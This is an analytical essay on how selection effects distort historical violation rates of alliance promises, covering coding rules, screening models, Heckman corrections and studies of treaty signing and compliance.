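# Selection effects in historical estimates of coalition reliability

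## What is the argument, and what does the historical record show?

A coalition is two or more actors who agree to act together toward a goal, with or without a written treaty. An alliance is a coalition of states that have promised each other in writing what each will do in a war or crisis. Political scientists who study coalition reliability have mostly looked at alliances, because the promises are written down and a war shows fairly plainly who kept them. Their basic measure is the violation rate, the share of promises broken among those that events tested. Most studies instead report the share kept.

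Estimates of alliance reliability have changed a great deal. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a critical review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reports that two 1980 studies, one by Sabrosky and one by Siverson and King, found that states joined their allies' wars in only 27 and 23 percent of cases. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) found that states kept their alliance promises 74.5 percent of the time. The early figures were hard to reconcile with theories of why governments sign treaties. A pact takes effort to negotiate and limits what a government can do, so governments would have little reason to sign one that partners ignore three times out of four.

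The higher figure resolves that puzzle but raises another. If governments sign only agreements they expect their partners to honour, then a good record of kept promises is poor evidence of how often mistrust stopped them from promising anything. This leads to the argument that violation rates understate how much cooperation is missing because promises cannot be trusted, and that a technology for making promises binding would bring about coalitions with no historical precedent. It helps to know what was counted before assessing this argument.

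### The counts and their rules

Sabrosky's count runs from 1816 to 1965, and Siverson and King's from 1815 to 1965. In both, the researchers checked whether the partners of an alliance member at war joined the fighting. Storm gives Sabrosky's result as 27 percent in her text and as 20 percent in a footnote on alliances of every type, both of which are low. But many alliances do not require their members to join a war, so this method treated a state that had promised to stay neutral, and did, as if it had failed its partner.

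Leeds and two colleagues read the treaties and found that many limit the promise to a particular enemy or region, and many do not require anyone to fight. They therefore counted a case only when the conditions written into the treaty had arisen (the *casus foederis*), and they judged each ally against its own promise. An ally kept its word if it fought or stayed neutral as promised, or if it fought beside its partner after promising only neutrality. It broke its word if it fought against its partner or stayed away after promising help. By this rule, allies kept about three in four of their promises from 1816 to the Second World War.

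A later war shows how much the reading matters. When India attacked Pakistan in 1971, the United States was Pakistan's partner in SEATO, a Southeast Asian defence treaty, but the text limited the American obligation to communist aggression. On the 1980 rule the American absence is a failure. On the treaty's own terms no promise had come due. (As it happens, a separate agreement of 1959 did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence, so the war still yields a test of an American promise, just under a different document.)

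Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the treaty-reading approach to 2003 and found that allies kept 50 percent of their promises across all types of pact. The rate fell sharply around 1945. A 2023 critique of what American alliances cost, published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, puts it at 66 percent before the Second World War and 22 percent after, using what appear to be Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figures.

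For defence pacts alone, which are promises to fight for a partner under attack, the record after 1945 is even worse. Storm, using Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, reports 59 tests between 1816 and 1944 and 43 between 1945 and 2003, with 41.18 percent of promises kept overall and 13.95 percent in the later period. Those percentages correspond to 42 of 102 promises kept overall and 6 of 43 in the later period, which leaves 36 of 59, or 61 percent, before 1945. The later figure rests on only six kept promises, a very small number to support a claim about the modern world.

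The coding rules are strict. A test requires a war between recognised states with at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months. An ally counts as taking part only if it lost at least 100 soldiers or sent at least 1,000 troops. If one war triggers several alliances, each is coded as a separate case.

Storm objects to several of these choices, and her strongest evidence concerns the United States. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code the United States as having honoured none of its alliance promises since 1945. Storm traces this result to five cases: the two Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, the 1971 war over Bangladesh, and the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, which counts twice because Washington had defence commitments to both sides. The United States could not have fought for either country in the 1969 war without fighting against an ally. As for the Taiwan crises, almost every bilateral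 American defence treaty obliges the parties only to "act to meet the common danger" in line with their constitutions. A government that sends arms, moves forces into the area and backs its ally politically may well have done that, but it would still be coded as a violator because it did not enter the war.

Storm concludes that alliances may be more reliable than the counts suggest. She is probably right about the five American cases, but they are too few to explain the low figure for the later period. If each is one of the 43 entries, counting all five as promises kept would raise the total from 6 to 11, or about 26 percent. Something else would have to account for the rest of the shortfall.

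The newest estimates come from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), who collected updated data for *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* and measured reliability under different definitions, some with the alliance as the unit and some with the individual ally. They estimate that over two centuries, members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that a war invoked and violated about one-third. They also find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly among alliances with many members, but trace the low figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases. The post-1945 collapse therefore partly reflects the heavy weight of a few episodes in a small sample. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds leave to future research how much of the collapse this explains.

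| Count | Period | What counts as a test | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | an ally is at war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | an ally is at war | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816 to the Second World War | the treaty's own conditions have arisen | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all pacts | 1816–2003 | the treaty's own conditions have arisen in a war between states | 50% |
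| Same data, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | as above | 41% (42 of 102) |
| Same data, defence pacts only | 1945–2003 | as above | 14% (6 of 43) |
| Chiba and colleagues | about two centuries | a war invokes the alliance | about two-thirds |

Two-thirds of commitments kept seems the most defensible single figure for the whole period, but it averages a fairly good record before 1945 with a poor and thinly documented one since.

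### Two reasons why a deal does not happen

Everything in the argument turns on a distinction that the counts cannot make.

Suppose two small states, Arden and Brell, both border a strong, greedy neighbour. If each were certain that the other would fight for it, the neighbour would leave both alone, and they would lose almost nothing by making a pact. But once the neighbour's army has crossed into Arden, Brell is better off staying out than sharing in a defeat. Arden can foresee this, and no court can force Brell to fight. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all sides if they kept it, but at least one side expects another to gain by breaking it later and nothing can prevent the breach.

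In a different version of the story, Brell sells most of its grain to the strong neighbour and lives well on the proceeds, while Arden wants the neighbour broken up. A pact against the neighbour would leave Brell poorer even if Arden honoured every clause. This is a case of conflicting interests, where the sides want such different things that no deal would benefit them all, even one they were certain to keep. A guarantee wouldn't help, because Brell doesn't want what Arden is offering.

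A coalition may fail to form because the partners had too little to gain from it or because they did not trust each other to honour it. The treaty series contains no treaty in either case, and real cases mix the two. *Fighting to Be Friends*, a formal study of how alliances form, ties the risk of abandonment to how far the partners' preferences diverge. When preferences are misaligned, the risk is large and discourages an alliance that would have benefited both. Interests that overlap only in part often give one side a reason to walk away later. The useful question about any missing coalition is therefore whether a deal would still have been worth making had each side been sure the other would honour it, because if so, mistrust deprived them of a benefit.

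### What a case must survive to enter the count

Before a promise can appear in any of the figures above, it has to travel a fairly long road:

possible partners → talks → signed treaty → a war that triggers the promise → promise kept or broken

Most pairs of states never discuss an alliance. Some have conflicting interests. Others would gain from an alliance but avoid one because they expect the other side to break it, which is called screening. Still others would help each other anyway and see no need for a written agreement. Gartzke and Gleditsch, in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, treat alliances as commitment devices, which make a state's claims about its future actions more credible, and reason that governments differ in how much they gain from formalising an alignment. If they are right, the data omit some of the most dependable partnerships as well as some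 of the least dependable.

Negotiations then eliminate more potential alliances. Negotiators may disagree over what each side wants, or one side may decide that the other's promise is worth too little. Unlike the pairs that never met, these failed talks leave some trace in diplomatic archives. When talks succeed, negotiators may have narrowed the commitment until it covers only what both sides expect to want to do. The treaty may therefore be much narrower than either side had hoped, which a count of broken promises doesn't measure.

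Because the datasets start with signed treaties, it is possible to count the alliances that were never tested by war. Storm counts 104 defence alliances in force at some time between 1816 and 1944, of which a war tested 53 percent, or about 55. Between 1945 and 2003 there were 178, and wars tested only 19 percent, or about 34. Roughly four out of five postwar defence alliances are therefore left out of the violation rate. Some had no war to respond to, and others may have been left out because they were so credible that nobody attacked. Some conflicts also fall outside the datasets' definitions. NATO members have invoked their mutual-defence clause, Article 5, once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the episode is not in the data because the attacker was not a state.

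At the last stage, the coder records each case as kept or broken using a rule for what counts as help, and that rule leaves out support short of war.

Selection biases the violation rate in both directions. Screening removes promises that would probably have failed, so signed treaties look more reliable than the full set of possible ones. When an alliance deters an attacker, a promise that would probably have been kept is never tested, so the tested treaties look less reliable than the signed ones. The violation rate reflects both effects, and the rate alone cannot show which was stronger.

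### The argument in five steps

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments, and actors in general, screen out agreements that they expect someone to break. The coalitions most exposed to a commitment problem therefore seldom form.
2. Those who do agree write self-enforcing terms, meaning terms that each party prefers to keep when the time comes, without an outside enforcer. Often this means less depth of cooperation: the agreement asks the parties to depart less from what they would have done without it.
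3. So the violation rate understates commitment problems. It registers the promises that failed in spite of these precautions, and misses the coalitions that never formed and the deeper terms that nobody dared to write.
4. So a commitment technology, any device or institution that lets an actor bind its future conduct in a way others can check, would enable many unformed coalitions, ones that would have benefited their members but that nobody ever agreed.
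5. All of this holds for coalitions among AI systems too.

Steps 1 and 2 have precedent in research on alliances. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) draws on formal models to argue that forming an alliance requires sacrifices, so leaders who form one are likely to fulfil it. In Leeds's data for 1816 to 1944, they did so 74.5 percent of the time. She attributes the remaining cases to low penalties for breaking a promise and to changes since the signing. We would expect a high share of kept promises if states signed carefully, but also if they were trustworthy and had no commitment problems. The 74.5 percent figure is therefore consistent with the argument but only weak evidence for it. Evidence that distinguishes the two explanations has to come from the negotiations and drafting that precede an alliance.

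The figures since 1945 are harder to reconcile with the argument. If governments screen, and write terms they will want to keep, allies should not fail 37 tests out of 43. Either governments signed much more carelessly after the war, or the tested alliances are an unusual subset of those signed, or the coding rules count adequate help as betrayal. Each explanation is probably partly right. The argument is also less interesting for this period, because its main point is that a reassuring number conceals a large loss, and a violation rate of 86 percent is not reassuring.

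Step 3 does not follow from the first two steps alone. Screening and careful drafting lower the violation rate, but if the weakest alliances are more likely to face war, that raises it, and the net effect could go either way. One can repair the step by reading it as a claim about lost cooperation rather than the violation rate, since a coalition that never forms is a loss whatever happens to those that do. On that reading, it is hard to deny that some loss exists, but its size remains an open question, and no version of the violation rate measures it.

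The distinction between the two kinds of failure matters most in the move to step 4, which holds only if mistrust prevented a good part of the missing coalitions. A commitment technology helps Arden and Brell when both want the pact and neither can rely on it, but not when Brell would rather go on selling grain. Someone could therefore accept that the record is missing a vast number of coalitions and still expect the technology to change little, because they think most of those coalitions failed for lack of a deal that all sides wanted.

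Step 5 is an extrapolation of another sort, since states made every promise in these datasets.

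## How can the choice of partners distort a violation rate?

Deciding whether to rely on a partner is much like deciding whether to place a bet. The sociologist James Coleman illustrated this in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a paper from the early 1980s, with the case of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without a payment of £200,000. The manager arranged the payment within minutes and without a contract. He knew exactly how much the bank could lose and roughly how much future business it might gain, but he had to guess whether the shipowner would repay. Coleman's rule is that someone indifferent to risk should trust if the odds of the other side proving trustworthy exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain.

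The same rule works for coalitions. Say that a kept promise is worth b to the actor who must decide, that abandonment costs c, and that staying out is worth nothing either way. The partner breaks faith with probability p. On average, joining is worth (1 − p)b − pc, which is positive only if

p < b/(b + c)

This is Coleman's rule with the terms rearranged. Suppose b is 1 and c is 3, so that an actor joins only when p is below 25 percent, and suppose p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across all possible partners. If every possible coalition formed, partners would break half of their promises. Because actors screen partners, only the quarter of coalitions with p below 25 percent form. The average p among these is 12.5 percent, so a historian who counted broken promises would find that partners broke only one promise in eight.

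If the loss from abandonment is instead nine times the gain from a kept promise, actors join only when p is below 10 percent, and the historian finds that 5 percent of promises were broken. If the loss equals the gain, the cutoff is 50 percent and the historian finds 25 percent. The possible partners are equally honest in all three cases, but the violation rate is lower where the loss is larger, because actors join fewer coalitions. Requiring consent from both sides removes still more coalitions but does not change the rate if the two sides' reliabilities are unrelated. When each side applies the 25 percent rule to the other, only one pair in sixteen forms a coalition, and the historian still finds that 12.5 percent of promises were broken.

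The alliance data allow a rough check of this model. Since nobody joins when p is above b/(b + c), the violation rate should stay below that cutoff, provided that governments are not systematically too optimistic and that tests fall on coalitions at random. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds estimate that members violated about a third of the alliances that a war invoked. Governments would accept that risk if the loss from abandonment was less than twice the benefit of a kept promise, which is believable. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, allies broke 37 of 43 promises under defence pacts after 1945. To accept that risk, governments would have to value a kept promise at more than six times the loss from abandonment, and it is hard to imagine many doing so. However, the rule leaves out the wars that a pact prevents, which can make even an unreliable ally worth having, and attackers may single out the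 pacts they expect to fail. The rule probably describes alliances before 1945 better than those since.

### When leaders misjudge their partners

Coleman's rule takes p as given. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that this leaves out how people estimate p, and he builds a model in which they can mistakenly trust someone who will cheat or refuse to trust someone who would not. Governments make both mistakes, so a more realistic model has to include them.

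In an invented example, there are 100 possible partnerships. Forty are sound, each with a 10 percent chance of breaking down if events test it, and 60 are shaky, each with a 60 percent chance. If all 100 formed and faced a test, 40 would break down on average, 4 of them sound and 36 shaky. Leaders judge 80 percent of each kind correctly and join the partnerships they judge sound, so they form 32 of the sound ones and, by mistake, 12 of the shaky ones.

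If tested, an average of 10.4 of these 44 coalitions would break, which is 23.6 percent, compared with 40 percent in the pool. The leaders are still following the earlier rule, under which they should accept any risk below 25 percent when b is 1 and c is 3, and 23.6 percent is just below that limit. On the evidence they have, they are also right to turn down the other 56 partnerships, of which 53 percent would break, although eight of those were sound.

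The size of the distortion depends on how well leaders judge:

| Partnerships that leaders judge correctly | Coalitions formed | Share that would break if tested | Gap from the pool's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40% | none |
| 70% | 46 | 29.6% | 10.4 points |
| 80% | 44 | 23.6% | 16.4 points |
| 90% | 42 | 17.1% | 22.9 points |
| 100% | 40 | 10% | 30 points |

If leaders judge potential partners correctly only half the time, they do no better than chance. Their coalitions are then a random draw from the pool, and the violation rate is unbiased. The bias is largest when leaders judge perfectly, because only sound partnerships form. The violation rate can therefore change between two periods even if states are as trustworthy as before. A rise from 17 to 24 percent, for example, could mean only that leaders had become worse at judging one another.

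The upper rows of the table assume that leaders act on their judgements, however poor. If abandonment does three times as much harm as a kept promise does good, leaders who knew that they were right less than about 78 percent of the time would sign nothing, and historians would have no promises to count. Coleman observed that a banker gathers information to move his estimate of the risk well away from the break-even point. Ambassadors and intelligence services do the same for governments, and the better they do it, the less the signed treaties resemble the pool of possible ones.

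### What a binding promise would add

Now give these leaders a commitment technology. How much it adds depends on why the shaky partnerships are shaky.

Suppose first that commitment problems account for 50 of the 60 percentage points of risk in shaky partnerships, and that the other 10 come from the kind of bad luck that affects sound partnerships too. A technology that removes the temptation to break the deal then lowers the risk in every shaky partnership to 10 percent. Leaders no longer need to guess which kind they are dealing with, so all 100 partnerships form, and 90 of them would survive a test, compared with 33.6 without the technology.

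Most of that gain of 56.4 lasting coalitions comes from partnerships that leaders had turned down. The 48 shaky ones contribute 43.2, and the eight sound ones, turned down by mistake, contribute 7.2. The 12 shaky coalitions that had formed anyway contribute only 6. A researcher working from the record alone would find about 10 broken promises, trace 6 of them to commitment problems, and conclude that binding promises would raise the number of lasting coalitions from 33.6 to 39.6, a gain of 6 instead of 56.4.

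Coleman's banking story is a small-scale example of this. The Amsterdam bank would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros, which took on the loss if he defaulted. The guarantee reduced what the Amsterdam bank stood to lose, c in the formula, so the bank would accept more risk even though the shipowner was no more honest. A study of only the bank's direct loans would have shown little about how much business such guarantees could bring.

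Now suppose instead that the 60 points come from conflicting interests. The leaders who formed 12 of these coalitions had misread what the other side wanted. For the 60 shaky partnerships the gain from a commitment technology is nil, because at least one side would lose by binding itself. (The eight sound partnerships that leaders misjudged might still benefit, since a partner's willingness to bind itself is good evidence that it means to stay. That would add 7.2 lasting coalitions at most.)

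### Why the record fits both worlds

In both versions of the example, leaders form the same 44 coalitions, and 23.6 percent of them would break if tested. A larger sample would only make the estimate of that percentage more precise. Economists call this an identification problem because a researcher cannot tell which version is true when both produce the same data. The versions differ in what the 48 rejected shaky pairs wanted, which the data don't show because those pairs signed nothing.

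Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, found this problem in research on regulatory treaties. Other scholars had seen that states mostly comply with these treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little, but states may comply so well because they make only the agreements that need little enforcement. Downs and colleagues compare these scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

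Downs and colleagues call it "hopelessly circular" to try to solve this problem by working out the full set of possible agreements, because that requires knowing what states want, which is very hard to observe directly. This seems right if treaties are the only evidence, but we might still learn about those preferences from other sources.

We also can't infer the size of the pool from the violation rate. Suppose there were 1,200 shaky partnerships instead of 60, and leaders spotted 99 percent of them. They would still accept 12, along with the same 32 sound ones, and the violation rate would still be 23.6 percent. But they would have turned down 1,196 partnerships instead of 56.

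### Three quantities

Much of the disagreement about what the alliance record means comes from conflating the violation rate, the share of failures caused by commitment problems, and the number of coalitions that never formed.

In the example with 60 shaky partnerships, the violation rate is 23.6 percent whether those partnerships suffer from commitment problems or conflicting interests. The number of unformed coalitions differs, because it includes only those that would have benefited their members. There are 56 if the shaky partnerships suffer from commitment problems, but only 8 if they suffer from conflicting interests, all of them sound partnerships that leaders misjudged.

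The share of failures that commitment problems cause depends on how well governments spot them compared with conflicting interests, since governments screen out both. Suppose that 30 of the 60 shaky partnerships have a commitment problem, the other 30 have conflicting interests, and both kinds break equally often. If leaders spot 90 percent of the commitment problems but only 60 percent of the conflicting interests, they mistakenly form 3 coalitions with a commitment problem and 12 with conflicting interests. Commitment problems then cause a fifth of the failures among the shaky coalitions that formed, although they account for half of the shaky partnerships in the pool. With the two percentages swapped, the share is four-fifths. If leaders spot both equally well, the share is half, and broken promises are a fair guide to causes even if the overall violation rate is badly distorted.

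The direction of the bias therefore depends on which cause is easier to foresee. Conflicting interests are often public. Anyone in Arden could see that Brell was selling its grain to the strong neighbour. If governments reliably avoid such partners, the promises that are still broken will mostly reflect commitment problems, and the record will exaggerate how common those problems are. But a government can hide its aims, and its aims can change, while a commitment problem follows from the situation itself. Arden needs no inside information to work out that Brell will be better off staying at home once the neighbour's army has crossed the border. Leeds attributed some broken alliance promises to changes after the signing, and governments cannot screen partners for changes that nobody predicted. In alliances, conflicting interests therefore seem a little harder to foresee than commitment problems,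 which would mean that broken promises understate the share of commitment problems, but nobody has measured how well governments foresee either cause.

Downs and colleagues argue that selection should distort a sample of violations less than a sample of treaties, which gives some reason for optimism about learning from broken promises. Agreements that tempt their members to cheat should break more often than agreements that merely coordinate what everyone wants to do, so they will make up a large part of the violations even if states sign few of them. The invented numbers show the same pattern. Shaky partnerships make up 60 percent of the pool but only 27 percent of the coalitions that form. They would account for 90 percent of the broken promises if the whole pool formed, and for 69 percent of those that a historian would find. The distortion among violations is smaller but still substantial.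 However, Downs and colleagues are comparing agreements that tempt the parties to cheat with agreements that do not. Their argument does not show that commitment problems and conflicting interests appear in the right proportions among the violations.

### Correcting for selection

Economists met a similar difficulty in wage data. A woman's wage appears in the data only if she has a job, and she takes one only if it pays more than her time at home is worth to her. The wages of women who work are therefore a poor guide to what other women could earn. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (working paper 1977, published in *Econometrica* in 1979), Heckman showed that researchers can treat this as an ordinary missing-variable problem and, under certain assumptions, can estimate the variable and include it in the analysis.

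Suppose that a common enemy makes allies more reliable. A pair of states without a common enemy will sign only if it has some other strength that no dataset records, such as a close friendship between two foreign ministers. The signed alliances without a common enemy will then have such hidden strengths more often than the others, and will look nearly as reliable. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that a common enemy hardly matters.

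A researcher who applies her results only to the alliances that formed can still be wrong about what causes violations. The violation rate itself is accurate for that group, since 23.6 percent correctly describes the 44 coalitions in the example. But Signorino (2002) points out in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations* that if whatever brought cases into the sample is related to the outcome, and the researcher does not model it, her estimates of what causes the outcome are wrong even for the cases in the sample.

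Heckman's correction, in the terms of this example, is

E[y | x, formed] = xβ + ρσλ(w)

The left side is the average reliability, y, of the alliances that formed among pairs with recorded characteristics x. The term xβ is the average for all pairs with those characteristics, whether or not they formed an alliance, which is what the researcher wants to know. The last term is the distortion, where w measures how likely the pair was to form an alliance, judging by what the researcher can observe. The function λ(w) is the height of the normal curve at w divided by the area to its left. It is close to zero for pairs that were almost certain to form an alliance, and it grows as forming one becomes less likely. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on forming an alliance and the unrecorded influences on keeping it, and σ is the spread of the influences on keeping it.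 The distortion disappears if ρ is zero, but ρ is positive when governments screen well on things no dataset records.

Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, set out the steps. The researcher first uses a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how likely each pair was to form. She then calculates λ for each pair that did, and adds it as a variable to an ordinary regression. Modelling selection can change a study's conclusion. Winship and Mare describe studies within American colleges in which scores on the SAT, an admissions test, barely predict who will graduate. When Manski and Wise modelled the decisions to apply, admit and enrol together with graduation, they found that the scores strongly predicted graduation.

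The correction first requires data on the pairs of states that did not form alliances, which a list of treaties does not contain. In Heckman's terms, the list is a truncated sample rather than a censored one, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a case was to be observed. Researchers can add the missing pairs, because 190 states make only 17,955 pairs, and governments and scholars have recorded the trade, borders and armies of most of them. This soon becomes impractical for larger coalitions, as the same states make more than a million groups of three.

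The researcher also needs a variable that affected whether a pair formed an alliance but not whether it kept its promises. Winship and Mare explain that without one, the correction depends entirely on the exact curve of λ, which researchers can seldom justify. Such a variable is hard to find for alliances because shared ideology, trade and common enemies all plausibly make an alliance both easier to sign and easier to keep. A storm that cancelled a summit might qualify, but such accidents are too rare for much statistical analysis.

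Finally, the unrecorded influences have to follow the normal curve, at least approximately. Winship and Mare report that when they don't, the resulting bias is minimal if three-quarters of the cases are in the sample but substantial in almost all settings if fewer than half are. Most pairs of states never form an alliance, so alliance data fall into the second group. In studies of job training that could be checked against randomised experiments, the corrected estimates were closer to the experimental results than those from ordinary regression. But they were often still far off and changed with the choice of variables, and Winship and Mare conclude that the method is "no panacea".

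Selection is also harder to correct for when actors choose their partners strategically. For yes-or-no outcomes like a kept promise, political scientists use a two-stage relative of Heckman's model, and Signorino lists Smith's 1996 work on alliance reliability among the applications. The first stage usually treats the decision to enter as a weighted sum of recorded characteristics. An actor who screens partners makes a more complicated calculation, weighting its payoffs from a kept and a broken promise by how likely each is. Signorino simulated states that decide in this way and analysed the results with the usual model. The usual model outperformed a strategic model only when the states were almost completely uncertain about each other's preferences. As the states became better at judging one another, it increasingly underestimated ρ, the correlation it uses to detect selection. The usual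 model is therefore least trustworthy when leaders have good foresight, which is also when the violation rate is most misleading.

Even a perfect correction would recover only the violation rate for the whole pool. In the example, it would raise the estimate from 23.6 to 40 percent whether the shaky partnerships suffered from commitment problems or conflicting interests. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs evidence about what the partners who walked away wanted, such as the minutes of failed talks.

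## Do governments avoid promises they expect to break?

The argument begins with the claim that governments turn down agreements they expect to be broken. A government may doubt its partner, as when Arden doubts that Brell would march. It may also doubt itself, if it suspects that a recession or a new cabinet would make the promise too hard to keep. Either doubt can stop a treaty, but only doubt about a partner is a commitment problem. A commitment technology, which makes promises harder to break, would ease doubt about a partner. It would not reassure a government that doubts itself, and it might scare that government off, because a promise it cannot escape is more dangerous than one it can drop.

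### What signing and breaking cost

Formal models give good reasons to expect governments to screen their promises carefully. *A Winning Proposition?*, Long's paper on why allies join some wars and not others, summarises three such models from the 1990s. In Morrow's 1994 model, states are unsure who would fight for them, and those with common interests sign alliances to make their intentions known. Other states take these alliances seriously because an alliance is a considerable burden in peacetime. In Smith's 1995 model, an attacker decides whether to strike, a victim whether to resist, and an ally whether to intervene. Almost every alliance in the model should be reliable, because states form only the alliances that benefit them. Fearon, in 1997, treated an alliance as a way for a government to tie its own hands. A government that offers a partial commitment when it could make a full one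 reveals that its resolve is weak, so bluffing gains it little.

In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the research, Simmons (2010) explains that obstacles to joining a treaty, such as a hard fight over ratification, screen out governments that do not intend to comply. The consequences of a breach can constrain governments that have already joined.

A short calculation shows how these costs interact. Let s be what a government gains from having signed, k the cost of signing, r the cost of breaking the promise, and q the chance that it will break it. The government signs if s − k − qr is positive, which means

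q < (s − k)/r

If s = 3, k = 1 and r = 10, only governments with less than a 20 percent chance of breaking the promise will sign. Assuming q is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every promise is tested, the signatories will break 10 percent of them. If the penalty for breaking a promise, r, is only 4, the cutoff rises to 50 percent and signatories break 25 percent of their promises. At r = 2, every government signs and half the promises fail. A large enough penalty therefore also keeps out the governments most likely to break their promises, because they consider it before signing.

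A greater burden of signing also screens out more governments. With r at 10, raising k from 1 to 2 halves the cutoff to 10 percent. But if breaking the promise carries no penalty, k doesn't separate sincere governments from insincere ones, since every government signs as long as s is larger than k, whatever it intends to do afterwards. A burdensome ratification is good evidence of sincerity only if insincere governments would get less out of the treaty or would be penalized for breaking it.

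### Who broke their promises before 1945

The models imply that violations should be rare or absent, yet allies broke about a quarter of the promises that wars tested between 1816 and 1944. Leeds attributed these violations to low penalties for breaking a promise and to changes since the signing, and her data supported both explanations.

Allies were much more likely to break a promise if their power or way of making policy had changed since the signing. Nondemocratic states and major powers also broke more promises than other states, and Brett Ashley Leeds argued that they suffer less when they do.

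Screening would produce this pattern. If governments seldom sign treaties they expect to fail, the failures that do occur should come from unforeseen events and from governments that had little to lose by taking a chance. In the calculation above, these governments have a low r and sign even when q is fairly high.

However, governments with no foresight could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose Arden and Brell sign a pact because they are on good terms, without considering the future. Ten years later, a coup in Brell brings in rulers who dislike Arden and refuse to help when a neighbour attacks it. The record then contains a broken promise that followed a change in policymaking, just as it would if both governments had weighed every risk. States rarely sign pacts with states they already oppose, so almost any alliance that fails will fail after something has changed. Attackers can also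 see these changes and may choose that moment to strike, which would add more of the altered alliances to the record.

It is also not obvious that partners screened very hard. They could see at the signing whether a prospective ally was a great power or an autocracy, so a partner who cared only about the risk of a breach should have avoided both. The rule for trusting a partner, p < b/(b + c), may explain why small states allied with great powers anyway. A great power's help is worth more, so b is larger and a small state will accept a higher risk of abandonment to get it. This reasoning is harder to apply to autocracies.

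The finding about autocracies is disputed. Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were the less reliable allies. In Long's summary, they attributed this to shifting majorities and interest group influence, and measured reliability by whether allies intervened in a war. Leeds counted whether allies did what their treaty required, which might be only to stay neutral. Her result also stops at 1944, and *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* found a sharp break in reliability at about that point.

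### Asking the people who sign

A record of broken promises cannot show what governments were thinking when they signed, or why others declined to sign. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) put the question to 95 Americans who might plausibly take part in such decisions. The participants had an average of 22 years' experience in government, business or interest groups, and included former members of Congress, trade negotiators and senior Treasury officials.

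Each participant read about an international trade agreement that would benefit a country more if other countries also joined and complied. A random half read that an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, by taking away some of the treaty's benefits. The others read that the treaty had no formal means of punishment. Participants used a five-step scale, with each step covering 20 percentage points, to rate how likely they were to sign. They then learned that their own country had a 50 percent chance of being unable to meet its obligations, and rated their willingness again.

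Respondents' willingness to sign fell by an average of 0.74 steps, or about 15 percentage points. Before the news, more than six in ten put their chance of signing above 60 percent, and afterwards fewer than four in ten did. Formal enforcement increased the fall by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

If the participants did not fear the official penalty, they may have feared a loss of reputation or informal retaliation, as Hafner-Burton and colleagues suspect. Participants made 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days, and those who chose to wait more often counted as more patient. The news of a likely default put off the most patient participants by about 11 points more than the least patient. We would expect this if they were worried about long-term consequences such as a damaged reputation, but patience was not randomly assigned,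 so it may stand in for some other trait.

The experiment is good evidence that experienced officials dislike making promises their country may not keep, even when no court or committee will punish a breach. The researchers acknowledge some of its limits. They chose a very large default risk, 50 percent, partly so that a small sample would reveal an effect. They did not measure how much risk participants had assumed at the start. They also reminded everyone that default could damage the country's credibility, which may have contributed to the drop in both groups. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect of enforcement, so the researchers seem too confident in rejecting the idea that enforcement deters governments that doubt they will keep their promises.

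The more important limit for the argument about lost coalitions is that the bad news concerned the participants' own country, and nobody learned that a partner was likely to default. The experiment therefore shows officials holding back because they doubted their own country, which binding promises would not fix. It provides less evidence about commitment problems, although Hafner-Burton and colleagues mention in passing that earlier studies found people more willing to join an agreement if it had an enforcement mechanism. The likely reason is that enforcement reassures them about the other members, which suggests that doubts about partners do hold some people back.

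### The dispute over Article VIII

Treaties that governments can obey or break every year allow a different test, because researchers can compare a country's conduct before and after it signs. One example is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Members that accept it promise, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions, so a resident who buys foreign goods can obtain the currency to pay for them. A member can accept the obligation at any time but cannot formally withdraw, and the Fund neither rewards countries for accepting nor punishes them for staying out.

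In 2000 Simmons found that countries that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict current account payments than countries that had not. She concluded that governments stake their reputations on the promise and then take care to keep it. Von Stein (2005) argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that much of the difference in restrictions existed before the countries accepted the article.

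Using Simmons's records of up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, von Stein found restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations of signatories and 76 percent of those of non-signatories. But the change began about four years before signing, when the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. After allowing for other recorded differences, von Stein could not distinguish how countries behaved in those four years from how they behaved once they had signed. The Fund's own practice helps explain this, since its officials encouraged members to remove their restrictions and usually urged them to sign only afterward.

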